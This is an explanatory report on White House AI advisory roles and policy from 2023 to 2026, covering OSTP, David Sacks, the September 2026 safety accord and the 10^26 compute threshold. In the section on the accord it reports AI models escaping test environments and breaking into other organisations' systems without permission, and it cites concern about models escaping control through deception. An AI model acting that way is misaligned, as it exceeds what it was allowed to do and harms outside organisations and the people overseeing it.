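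The 1976 Act also allows up to four associate directors, subject to Senate confirmation. OSTP had all four in place for only about five of its first 45 years. Jimmy Carter had none confirmed, Donald Trump had one in his first term, and Joe Biden had nominated nobody by July 2023. Presidents usually appoint deputies who don't need confirmation, which is faster. Blevins and Roan note that confirmed officials sometimes have more influence when agencies disagree, so relying on unconfirmed deputies may mainly weaken OSTP's ability to coordinate agencies.

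### Whether titles matter

Some, but not all, presidents have given the OSTP director the title of Assistant to the President, which marks a senior White House aide and may bring better access.

| President | Science adviser | Assistant to the President? | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush | Allan Bromley | Yes | Developed the first national technology policy, but clashed with senior White House officials over federal support for commercial technology |
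| Clinton | John Gibbons, then Neal Lane | Yes | Interagency reviews fed into eight presidential decisions |
| George W. Bush | John Marburger | No | Started a research field on how science policy works |
| Obama | John Holdren | Yes | PCAST's leaders met the president several times |
| Trump, first term | Kelvin Droegemeier | No | Took office two years into the term, but ran both councils without the title |
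| Biden | Eric Lander, then Arati Prabhakar | Yes, with Cabinet rank | Worked on semiconductors, AI and public access to research |

The advisers with the title seem to have done somewhat more. But a president who cares about science is more likely both to award the title and to take the advice, so the table can't show that the title was the reason they did more. Trump left the director's job empty for two years before he declined to give Droegemeier the title, which suggests he already had little interest in the post. In his second term he gave Michael Kratsios both the job and the title.

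Killian and DuBridge make a better comparison because both were full-time presidential science advisers who headed the same committee. Eisenhower sought Killian's advice, while Nixon rejected DuBridge's advice on the airliner and had him defend the decision. The two advisers differed in which president they served and how badly that president needed scientists.

In 2021, Biden became the first president to put the science adviser in the Cabinet, which is the strongest test of whether formal rank matters. Supporters had argued for years that a Cabinet seat would give the adviser better access and more authority. Skeptics replied that the seat matters only if the president makes decisions with the Cabinet, and that under a president who relies on White House staff, the adviser would do better as an assistant to the president.

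Cabinet rank had modest results. Lander, the first science adviser to hold it, resigned in February 2022 after a White House inquiry found credible evidence that he had bullied staff. For the next seven months, Alondra Nelson ran OSTP as acting director while Francis Collins covered the science adviser's other duties. Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, a major law on semiconductors and research, during those months. In October, within weeks of Prabhakar's confirmation, OSTP released the AI Bill of Rights, which was not binding on companies. It is hard to see what Cabinet rank added to either document. OSTP's appropriation rose from $5 million in fiscal 2021 to almost $8 million in fiscal 2023, and the rank may have helped with that, but it gave the director no new power over agencies.

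### Closeness and candour

Many people who have studied the post think an adviser's influence depends mainly on closeness to the president. Rigden argues that scientists may never have had a firmer influence on national policy than under Eisenhower, and attributes this to direct access and a president who wanted their advice. Evans adds that one of the adviser's most important jobs is killing bad ideas, which usually leaves no public trace. Only someone in the room at the right moment can do this. Eisenhower's 1957 refusal to build a missile defence is a rare case that historians can see.

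Primack and von Hippel wrote in *Advice and Dissent* that officials had learned to use science advisers to mislead Congress and the public, so an adviser had to ask whether the job was to advise or to "legitimize." Quitting would deprive the government of good advice, but staying might lend a scientist's name to a bad decision. Primack and von Hippel sided with the scientists who spoke out, and this shaped their choice of cases, but DuBridge's own letters support their account.

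Those letters also show that DuBridge was candid with the administration in private, while Congress got the misleading version. Closeness to the administration may also distort private advice, if advisers drop arguments they expect to lose, but this is hard to check because the advice is secret.

*The Honest Broker* (2007), by the political scientist Roger Pielke, distinguishes an "issue advocate", who tries to narrow the decision maker's choices towards one option, from an "honest broker", who sets out the range of options and leaves the choice to the decision maker. Pielke accepts both roles, but objects to advocates who claim that science alone dictates their preferred policy. By this standard, DuBridge began as a frank adviser and became an advocate for a choice he had opposed, while Garwin was openly an advocate.

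Pielke also thinks a committee with varied views is better placed than one person to be an honest broker. PSAC's members had the further advantage of holding other jobs. DuBridge would have had to give up his post to oppose Nixon openly, while Garwin risked only a part-time appointment. A full-time official could also speak up. Russell Train, who chaired the White House's environmental council, warned Congress in 1970 about the airliner's noise and its possible effects on the atmosphere, and Nixon later promoted him. But Train had asked for more study rather than an end to the project.

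What happened to PSAC is the strongest argument for discretion. If advisers testify against a president's programs, later presidents may consult only people who won't. This loss of access is smaller than it looks when the president has already stopped listening, as Johnson and Nixon had on missile defence, but it could be very large for an adviser who still has influence, as Killian did.

PCAST is a compromise between the two views. Its members are outsiders, but the president's science adviser usually chairs or co-chairs it, which is unusual for a federal advisory committee. The Congressional Research Service noted that this arrangement may make PCAST's recommendations more useful to the White House and more likely to lead to action, but may make the council less independent. The arrangement also puts the adviser in an awkward position whenever the other members disagree with the president.

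## AI advisers in the White House, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, the job of coordinating White House AI policy passed from a deputy chief of staff to a part-time adviser, then to the chief of staff, and then to the director of national intelligence. The Office of Science and Technology Policy had a director for nearly all of that time, but the director was never the main coordinator.

| Person | Post | Appointment | Answered to | Period of AI work |
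|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Reed | Deputy chief of staff for policy | President's choice | Chief of staff | 2023 to January 2025 |
| Ben Buchanan | Special adviser for AI | White House staff | Worked with Reed | 2023 to January 2025 |
| Arati Prabhakar | OSTP director | Senate vote | President | October 2022 to January 2025 |
| David Sacks | Special adviser for AI and crypto | President's choice, part-time | President | January 2025 to March 2026 |
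| Michael Kratsios | OSTP director | Senate vote | President | Since March 2025 |
| Sriram Krishnan | Senior policy adviser for AI | White House staff, at OSTP | Worked with Sacks | 2025 to June 2026 |
| Dean Ball | Senior policy adviser at OSTP | OSTP staff | Kratsios | April to August 2025 |
| Susie Wiles | Chief of staff | President's choice | President | About March to November 2026 |
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence, head of the Super Intelligence Force | Senate vote for the intelligence post, president's choice for the Force | President and chief of staff | Since October 2026 |

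### Biden's team

Joe Biden gave the AI work to Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff for policy. Reed was not a technologist, but he had spent decades in Democratic politics and could get Cabinet secretaries to return his calls. The expertise came from Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University scholar of AI and cybersecurity who became special adviser for AI, and Arati Prabhakar, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Prabhakar was an applied physicist who had run DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

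Biden's October 2023 order created a White House AI Council, chaired by Reed, that included much of the Cabinet. Prabhakar had Cabinet rank and a job established by law, but she was one of more than two dozen council members under a chairman the Senate had never confirmed.

The team first produced a set of promises from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In July 2023 the companies told the White House that they would have insiders and outsiders test their models for security before release, although no law required it.

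Biden seems to have needed little persuading. A president can judge a cloned voice without the help he would need with almost any technical memo. Reed told the Associated Press that fake images and cloned voices had impressed and alarmed Biden, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which the two men watched at Camp David, had given him more to worry about.

Reed's and Buchanan's AI roles existed only because Biden wanted them. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the executive order that had created the White House AI Council, and he had no obligation to replace either man.

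### Sacks and the rules for part-time advisers

In December 2024 Trump named David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had hosted a fundraiser for him that summer, as his adviser on AI and crypto. Sacks served as a "special government employee", a category Congress created so the government could borrow outsiders for short periods. Special government employees may work for the government for no more than 130 days in any 365, about half the working days in a year, and can keep their outside jobs.

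They are subject to the main conflict-of-interest law, which makes it a crime for officials to take part in a matter that would affect their own finances. But the White House can waive the ban if it decides the financial interest is too small to be likely to affect the person's work. Sacks got two waivers in 2025, one for crypto and one for AI. According to the crypto waiver, he and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million of crypto-related investments, at least $85 million of it his own.

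The New York Times reported in November 2025 that David Sacks still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI, and that policies he promoted could help some of these investments. Senator Elizabeth Warren and several colleagues had already asked whether he had exceeded the 130-day limit for special government employees.

Sacks and his spokeswoman rejected the story. They said that he had followed the rules, that government ethics officials had told him which kinds of AI investment to sell and which he could keep, and that public service had cost him money.

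He may well have followed the rules, but critics objected partly to the rules themselves, which let an official help set policy for an industry while owning stakes in hundreds of its companies. Outsiders also could not work out how much he stood to gain, because the published documents did not give the value of his remaining stakes.

Trump had little reason to discount Sacks's advice as biased, since the two already agreed about regulation. Sacks's investments probably hurt his credibility more with Congress and the public, who had to take his word that the risks of AI were manageable.

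In late March 2026, Sacks said that he had used up his allotted days as special adviser and would continue as co-chair with Kratsios of PCAST, the council of outside advisers. He thus left a post that Trump's orders had assigned to help draft plans and stayed on a council that can only write reports, though he could still call the president.

The law is also less strict for council members. Officials can waive the conflict-of-interest ban for someone on a federal advisory committee by certifying that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential for a conflict, without having to find that the financial interest is small. That test makes it easier to appoint industry leaders, and Trump's first appointments to PCAST, also in March, included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin.

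### The specialists at OSTP

Michael Kratsios, whom the Senate confirmed as OSTP director in March 2025, held the most secure of the advisory posts, a full-time position created by statute. He is the person Congress calls to testify about White House AI policy. The House Science Committee's hearing charter, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), lists him as the only witness for a subcommittee's January 2026 hearing on the plan.

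Dean Ball, a think-tank writer on AI policy, joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in April 2025, helped draft the Action Plan, and left in August, a few weeks after it was published. He had time to contribute ideas to the plan but left before agencies had done much to carry it out. Sriram Krishnan, an engineer and former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, stayed until June 2026.

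The White House lost both its special adviser and its senior AI policy adviser within three months, while it was deciding how to respond to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with alarming hacking capabilities.

### The chief of staff takes over

Trump did not name a successor to Sacks for six months, and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, took over the coordination. The Information wrote that she had been the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for the previous eight months, which puts the start of her role at about the time Sacks left his post.

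Wiles had run Trump's 2024 campaign and had no background in AI. Her power came from controlling what reached the president and from Cabinet secretaries believing her when she told them what he wanted. She had no department, program budget or statutory power over companies.

The other important figure, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, did run a department, one that can act against banks and impose sanctions. The June 2026 order gave him part of the work on measuring models' cyber capabilities. According to Curi, he and Wiles worked behind the scenes to encourage some oversight, including the voluntary reviews of new models that the Commerce Department manages. By October, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had put top models through those reviews.

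The White House may have considered a stronger version of this policy that spring. On May 4 the New York Times reported that it was considering a working group that could oversee the testing of powerful models before release. In Hardin (2026), *White House working group on AI*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, welcomed the move as "a recognition that Big Tech cannot self-regulate." The order of June 2 instead directed the government to work "collaboratively with the private sector", a passage highlighted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), and kept the early-access scheme voluntary.

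Wiles and Bessent therefore got a voluntary review process that companies do use, and it has changed what developers do before release.

### The September 2026 safety pact

Over the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of accidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also reported that models had reached beyond their tests. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from September 17 to 20, six weeks before the midterm elections, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development.

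Trump said he would appoint a new AI adviser. Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, thought the move was an attempt to repair the AI industry's image and doubted it would work.

Within the administration, Bessent and Wiles favoured some oversight, while Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, worried that new rules would slow development or reduce competition among the leading companies. The companies also disagreed with each other. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been one of the most outspoken advocates of a slowdown.

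The text that Trump signed apparently came from none of them. Zuckerberg began thinking about a pact the week before, at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, according to a source quoted in Gold (2026), *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*. He pitched it to Trump at the dinner and later drafted it, according to reports summarised in Stan (2026), *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. But Zuckerberg said publicly that the companies' leaders had drafted the principles, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. In both accounts, people in industry did the drafting.

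On September 29 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence over lunch. The executives represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out its four layers:

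1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
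4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The 2023 promises covered testing before release, while the accord also covers training and specifies who inside the company should be told about problems. Large companies already organise financial control this way, and the design is sensible because it is harder for a chief executive to hide problems from a board committee that gets reports directly from an auditor.

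The companies have no legal duty to follow the accord. It states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out. Trump called the accord "morally binding." House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles with voluntary commitments. According to the accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

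Scott Kupor, who directs the U.S. Office of Personnel Management, has a better argument for taking it seriously. He and other officials told Curi that outside audits and reports to boards have severe consequences under securities law. If a company falsely tells investors that an auditor checks its safety controls, they may be able to sue for fraud. Shareholders could also take action against directors who read about a dangerous fault and do nothing.

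That gives the pledge some legal weight, but securities law protects investors. It does little for a hospital whose network an escaped model has damaged, unless the damage also lowers the AI company's share price, and it sets no standard for safety controls. A company could also limit its exposure by promising investors less.

Outside experts disagreed about the accord in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was skeptical of relying so heavily on self-policing when hacking incidents were likely to get worse as models improved. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society wanted legal liability and regulation.

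It is also hard to tell what the accord changed. The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Safety advocates want decisions like this, but the accord is unlikely to have caused it. Better evidence of the accord's effect would be a company hiring an auditor it had not planned to hire, or a board committee holding back a model after reading the auditor's report.

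Political convenience explains much of the timing. Trump had promised hours earlier never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, and voluntary standards let him respond to public alarm without breaking that promise. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also had other reasons to listen to the signatories. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI as its president, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025. But Trump had opposed new AI rules since taking office, so he probably would have favored a voluntary pact without the donations.

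### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump said that a board of about ten people might oversee AI safety, and that he would soon choose someone to lead AI policy after talking to congressional leaders and the industry. Five days later, he instead announced a task force of officials.

Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on October 4. Its job is to coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI and ensure the technology improves Americans' lives, a much wider mandate than checking whether six companies keep their promises. It will also consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal task force* (2026).

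Four officials lead the Super Intelligence Force: Clayton, Kupor, Michael and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Kratsios is not one of the leaders, and none of the four is an AI researcher. But Clayton, a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, knows the body of law that Kupor is counting on.

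The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). As a group, it can recommend rules to the president but can't give orders to companies.

It is also temporary. Kupor, whom Curi described as a co-chair, said it would work for 120 days. If that period began with Trump's post, it ends on February 1, 2027. Kupor planned to begin by asking the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries what they wanted, while Clayton kept track of the intelligence agencies. He said one possible result was dividing AI regulation among existing federal agencies.

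Kupor was wary of legislation. He argued that fixed rules could soon become obsolete and have unintended effects because AI changes so fast. This is a fair objection to a law that lists dangerous capabilities or sets a computing threshold, but a weaker one to a law that requires companies to report accidents or hire auditors, since those duties don't depend much on what the next model can do.

He also insisted that "there is no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the need to win. They may all agree on that, but the Force included people who had disagreed about oversight. Bessent wanted some, and Michael was suspicious of it. The report will probably be cautious enough for both to accept, unless Trump or Clayton sides with one of them.

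PCAST's report on AI's risks will come from a very different group. The council's members know the technology and the companies far better than most officials do, but several of them run or own large parts of the industry whose risks they are assessing. Zuckerberg and Huang also signed the accord, so a finding that self-policing is inadequate would imply that their own promise is not enough. If advice is more credible when it goes against the adviser's bias, that finding would deserve more attention than any other the council could make.

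### November's departures

The Force originally reported to Trump and Wiles. On November 6, days after Republicans lost control of Congress, Trump replaced Wiles as chief of staff with Stephen Miller (LAist, *Trump replaces Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller as chief of staff*, 2026). Wiles moved to a different role (Phillips, *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role*, 2026).

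Two weeks later Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, left as well. Miller had pushed for his departure, arguing that he lacked the credentials for the job, according to Matishak (2026), *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*. Cairncross's departure disrupted the plan for him and Kratsios to help run CAISSI.

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting cyber director. Within days, intelligence chief Jay Clayton was due to replace her temporarily while she sought Senate confirmation, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*. The law on vacant posts may explain the switch, since it often bars people from temporarily filling a job while the Senate considers them for it.

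The Information wrote of a "void" in AI and cyber policy after these changes. Clayton now has much of the work, on top of running the intelligence agencies. He is an overloaded boss in the terms of Aghion and Tirole's theory, so the staff who write his AI papers may have more real authority than their titles suggest.

### Who prevailed

Some of the evidence fits a simple account in which technical advisers lost out to officials with departments. Trump replaced a specialist post with coordination by his chief of staff, then put the work under people who mostly run agencies. Bessent and Wiles backed the reviews of new models, which were probably the most useful safety measure of the period. Under Biden, Buchanan and Prabhakar supplied much of the knowledge, but Reed ran the process.

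But Sacks did rather well without ever having a department. He wanted no mandatory testing or licensing of frontier models, and the government still had neither six months after he left the post. He had also argued for letting Nvidia sell more advanced chips abroad, and Trump moved that way in 2025. Neither result is strong evidence that advisers have influence, because Trump disliked regulation anyway and Huang was lobbying him about the chips. Kratsios's growing role at CAISSI is a clearer gain for an adviser, though it depended on the commerce secretary's invitation.

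Each side also included people with a department and people without one. Michael, who is at the Pentagon, agreed with Sacks, and Wiles, who had no department, agreed with Bessent. Few of the people arguing were technical experts in the way PSAC's physicists were. Sacks is an investor, and Kratsios studied politics.

The winner on the accord was Zuckerberg, a company executive who had a draft ready when the president wanted one. As a member of PCAST, he was also formally one of the president's outside advisers, with no budget or enforcement authority in government. Unlike Buchanan and Krishnan, he controlled a company that the agreement needed, so he could offer Trump part of the result along with the advice.

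The accord's most specific promise, that models should not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", followed months of disclosures about models doing exactly that. The companies had admitted these incidents, so nobody in the White House had to trust a worried adviser's judgement about them. This technical evidence seems to have determined what the promise covered, though it did not determine whether the promise would be binding.

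## Writing technical judgement into executive orders

Mark Zuckerberg's draft became a promise, which the companies can break. An adviser who drafts an executive order can have a more binding effect, because the order can direct officials to use their money and legal powers. The adviser can then influence how those officials act until a president changes the order.

David Sacks, for example, had no power to regulate anyone as special adviser for AI and crypto. But in December 2025, Trump ordered the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to consult Sacks and open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025). The commission would still have needed a legal basis to adopt one.

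### How a draft becomes an order

John Kennedy laid down the formal procedure in 1962, and orders typically still follow it, as Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explained in an overview for Congress. It has six steps:

1. **Proposal.** An agency or White House office writes a draft. An agency sends its draft to OMB with a letter explaining the purpose, the likely effect and the relation to existing law. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Routing and approval of drafts* also asks for seven copies.
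2. **Comment.** OMB collects objections and alternative wording from the agencies that the order would affect.
3. **Clearance.** The OMB director approves the draft or holds it back.
4. **Legal review.** The Justice Department checks its form and legality. Under the Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 11030* (1962), the draft must cite the legal authority behind it.
5. **Signature.** The president signs, asks for changes or does nothing.
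6. **Tasking.** The officials named in the text start work, often against a deadline.

OMB has cleared draft orders this way since the 1930s, according to the political scientist Rudalevige (2023). His book *By Executive Order* examined more than 500 orders and over 200 drafts that presidents never issued. Federal agencies had proposed the vast majority of the orders, and their resistance could stall or stop an order the president wanted. The law professor Tara Leigh Grove heard similar accounts from officials of four administrations, according to the law blog Notice & Comment.

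An adviser who wants an agency to test AI models usually has to win over the agency as well as the president. The agency's staff also know things the adviser may not, such as which statute would cover the task and whether anyone has time to do it.

Biden's AI order of October 2023 began with more senior officials. Bruce Reed led the work and chaired AI meetings scheduled three times a week, according to a Politico profile, *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. The national security adviser, the head of the National Economic Council and Arati Prabhakar of OSTP attended regularly. Security officials worried about hostile states, while economic officials worried about stifling American companies, and they could argue these points in the meetings before a draft reached OMB.

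Legal review limits what a drafter can put in an executive order. In *Proposed Executive Order Entitled “Federal Regulation”*, an opinion on an earlier order, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel accepted presidential oversight of agencies' rulemaking partly because it did not displace functions that the law gave to particular agencies. A careful drafter therefore looks for an official who already has the necessary power and writes the order to direct that official to use it.

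The president can decline to sign an executive order even after every office has approved the draft. On May 21, 2026, Trump postponed signing an AI order while company executives were on their way to the ceremony. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks and Zuckerberg had lobbied him against it. Sacks had left his White House post two months earlier, but he still had access to the president and helped to stop an order that current officials had finished drafting.

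The version that Trump signed on June 2 had the shorter, 30-day early-access period and a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) took these terms as a sign that the administration wanted visibility without a formal approval process. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) called the licensing clause the most important. The clause does not affect any powers the government has elsewhere, and the administration did require Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

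### How wording changes a task

"Shall" is the most useful word for a drafter to get into an order because it makes an instruction binding. Under Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), the commerce secretary "shall require" AI companies to report on their models. Biden only encouraged independent regulators to consider making safety guidance for critical infrastructure mandatory, and he left them out of the order's definition of "agency". Trump, who claims more control over independent regulators, used "shall" for the chairmen of two of them in December 2025.

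An executive order can use mandatory language for a weak task. Biden's order said that the OSTP director "shall" establish a framework to "encourage" makers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers' orders. This required the director to act but left screening voluntary for the companies.

The choice of official matters because that person needs the skills, standing and money to do the task. Trump's June 2026 order put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for information on AI-related software vulnerabilities. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* linked this choice to the importance of protecting banks and to Scott Bessent's own work with AI developers. Bessent had standing, but the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for a clearinghouse in its fiscal 2027 budget.

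Deadlines give advisers a date on which to question agencies about their progress. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) divided Biden's order into 150 requirements, a finer count than GAO's "over 100", and found deadlines on 72% of them, including 90% of those in the safety section. The Stanford researchers had found that agencies verifiably carried out tasks with deadlines in earlier AI orders considerably more often than those without. Some of that gap may come from the tasks themselves, because drafters can easily set a deadline for a report but not for an instruction to "prioritize" something.

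When an executive order requires a report to be published, outsiders can check it. Biden's order required the Treasury to issue a public report on AI-related cyber risks to financial institutions. The Homeland Security secretary's report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats went to the president instead. Secrecy is easier to defend for a report on biological weapons than for one on financial cybersecurity, but it makes a poor report harder to notice.

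Biden's order had the same "subject to the availability of appropriations" clause as Trump's of June 2026. The section of Biden's order on the Energy Department's AI testing tools repeated the condition, so the department had to write a plan but only had to carry it out as far as its existing funds allowed.

### The 10^26 threshold

The strongest borrowed power in Biden's order was a requirement to report on large AI models. The drafters called the models that worried them "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly useful models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could, for example, find and exploit software flaws, escape human control through deception, or make it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons.

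Nobody can reliably tell before training whether a model will fit that description, so the order used the total number of arithmetic operations in training as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department chose something better, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23.

The threshold of 10^26 operations is a total, like the distance on a car's odometer. News reports sometimes gave it as a speed, as KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024) did. The order set a separate speed threshold for computing clusters, 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days, but at a more realistic 40% of its maximum speed it would take about a month. The cluster rule therefore showed the government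 where someone could train a reportable model fairly quickly.

Six weeks before Biden signed the order, Jeff Alstott proposed the same figure to a Senate subcommittee (*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, 2023). Alstott was a scientist at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, and had worked at OSTP and the National Security Council. He suggested security rules for models trained with more than 10^26 operations because that was "several times larger than any AI system made before".

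The threshold of 10^26 operations exempted every existing product and applied to the next generation. It also covered few companies. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2024) associated 10^26 with a training run costing about $100 million, which very few American companies had paid for. The European Union had chosen 10^25, or about $10 million, and Clark predicted that it would regulate far more companies than it expected.

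Alstott's testimony is better evidence of influence than most, since it was on record beforehand and the number matches exactly. But *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that various scholars and AI companies had supported compute thresholds, so others may have suggested the same figure. Alstott may also have known what was already in the draft. In a hostile letter to RAND published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz cited a Politico report that a RAND "senior information scientist" (Alstott's title) and colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

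Cruz wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. It covered most of the same subjects, but with much weaker duties.

| What Alstott proposed | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Report clusters of over 10,000 advanced chips, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Required reports on clusters above 10^20 operations per second; told Commerce to propose rules on foreign customers of US cloud companies |
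| Require good security for models above 10^26 operations | Required companies to report what security they had |
| Independent safety assessment before, during and after training, with power to hold back unsafe models | Required companies to report the results of their own tests |
| A legal safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Had no equivalent in its safety section |
| Require gene synthesis companies to check their customers | Set up a framework to encourage such checks |
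| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Used the same framework, and made buying from companies that follow it a condition of federal life-science funding |

The cluster threshold also seems to have risen considerably. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision then usual for training, so reaching 10^20 operations per second would take roughly 100,000 chips, ten times the number in Alstott's example.

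Most of what was lost was the power to compel companies. A president could already make them answer questions, but probably needed a new law to make them pass a safety assessment before release. RAND supplied technical detail that fitted within existing law, and even a very persuasive adviser might not have achieved much more.

Cruz also pointed to a conflict of interest. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, and RAND had received $16 million for work on AI risks from Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the AI safety movement. Cruz argued that the order protected established companies. The threshold weakens that argument, because it imposed paperwork on the richest developers and spared their smaller rivals.

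The better objections to the threshold were technical. Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research nonprofit, saw "no clear scientific support" for treating computation as a measure of risk, KSL reported. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face said the metric was already becoming obsolete because developers were getting more out of smaller models. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute replied that it was, by general consensus, about the best measure available. JOLT Digest (2026) defends having a bright line on legal grounds, because a test with several qualitative parts would leave companies unsure whether the rules covered them. The drafters had allowed for the technical problems by telling the commerce secretary to update the threshold.

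### Borrowing a law from 1950

The drafters based the power to demand reports on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence. The act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of industry's capabilities. An earlier order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security.

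The bureau then had to explain how AI models were relevant to military supply. In the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), it argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI, so the government needed to know who was building the best models and whether those models were reliable and secure. It added that adversaries might use the models to develop weapons, and the defence industry had to prepare for that. This last argument covered nearly everything a safety adviser would want to ask about. It relied on a broad reading of a supply law, which a court might have rejected.

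Companies had to report three main kinds of information:

- their training plans, and how they protected training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave, along with any fixes. Until official testing guidance existed, this included tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and self-replication.

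The order gave the department 90 days to start collecting reports. The bureau sent a mandatory survey to the companies on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline.

In September 2024 the bureau proposed a regulation that would make the reporting quarterly. A company would email the bureau about any training run above 10^26 operations that it planned for the next six months. It would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify one. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

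The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that answering would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If there were five companies, that would be about half of one employee's time at each. The law firm Hinckley Allen warned its clients that failing to comply could bring civil and criminal penalties.

The proposal also raised the minimum network speed for a reportable cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data center, and left models trained on biological data to a separate survey. An adviser could hardly have settled such details in 2023, and the order had sensibly left them to the agency.

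### January 20, 2025

Comments on the proposal closed on October 11, 2024, about 100 days before Trump's inauguration. The department had not issued a final rule when he revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. The order was apparently the 59th item on his list of rescissions, judging by the subsection cited in the U.S. Code.

The revocation removed the instruction to demand reports but did not change the Defense Production Act. The bureau probably still had the legal authority to send out surveys, but the president no longer wanted them.

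Three days later Trump signed an order telling the science adviser, Sacks and the national security adviser to review all actions agencies had taken under Biden's order and identify any that stood in the way of the new policy. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed. None of the three reviewers could repeal another agency's rule, but the order let them choose which rules its head had to act on.

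A final regulation would have lasted somewhat longer, since an agency generally has to publish a proposal and take comments before repealing a regulation. Biden's drafters set a date for the first reports but none for a permanent rule, and the bureau took more than ten months to propose one. An early deadline for the rule might have given the reporting system another year.

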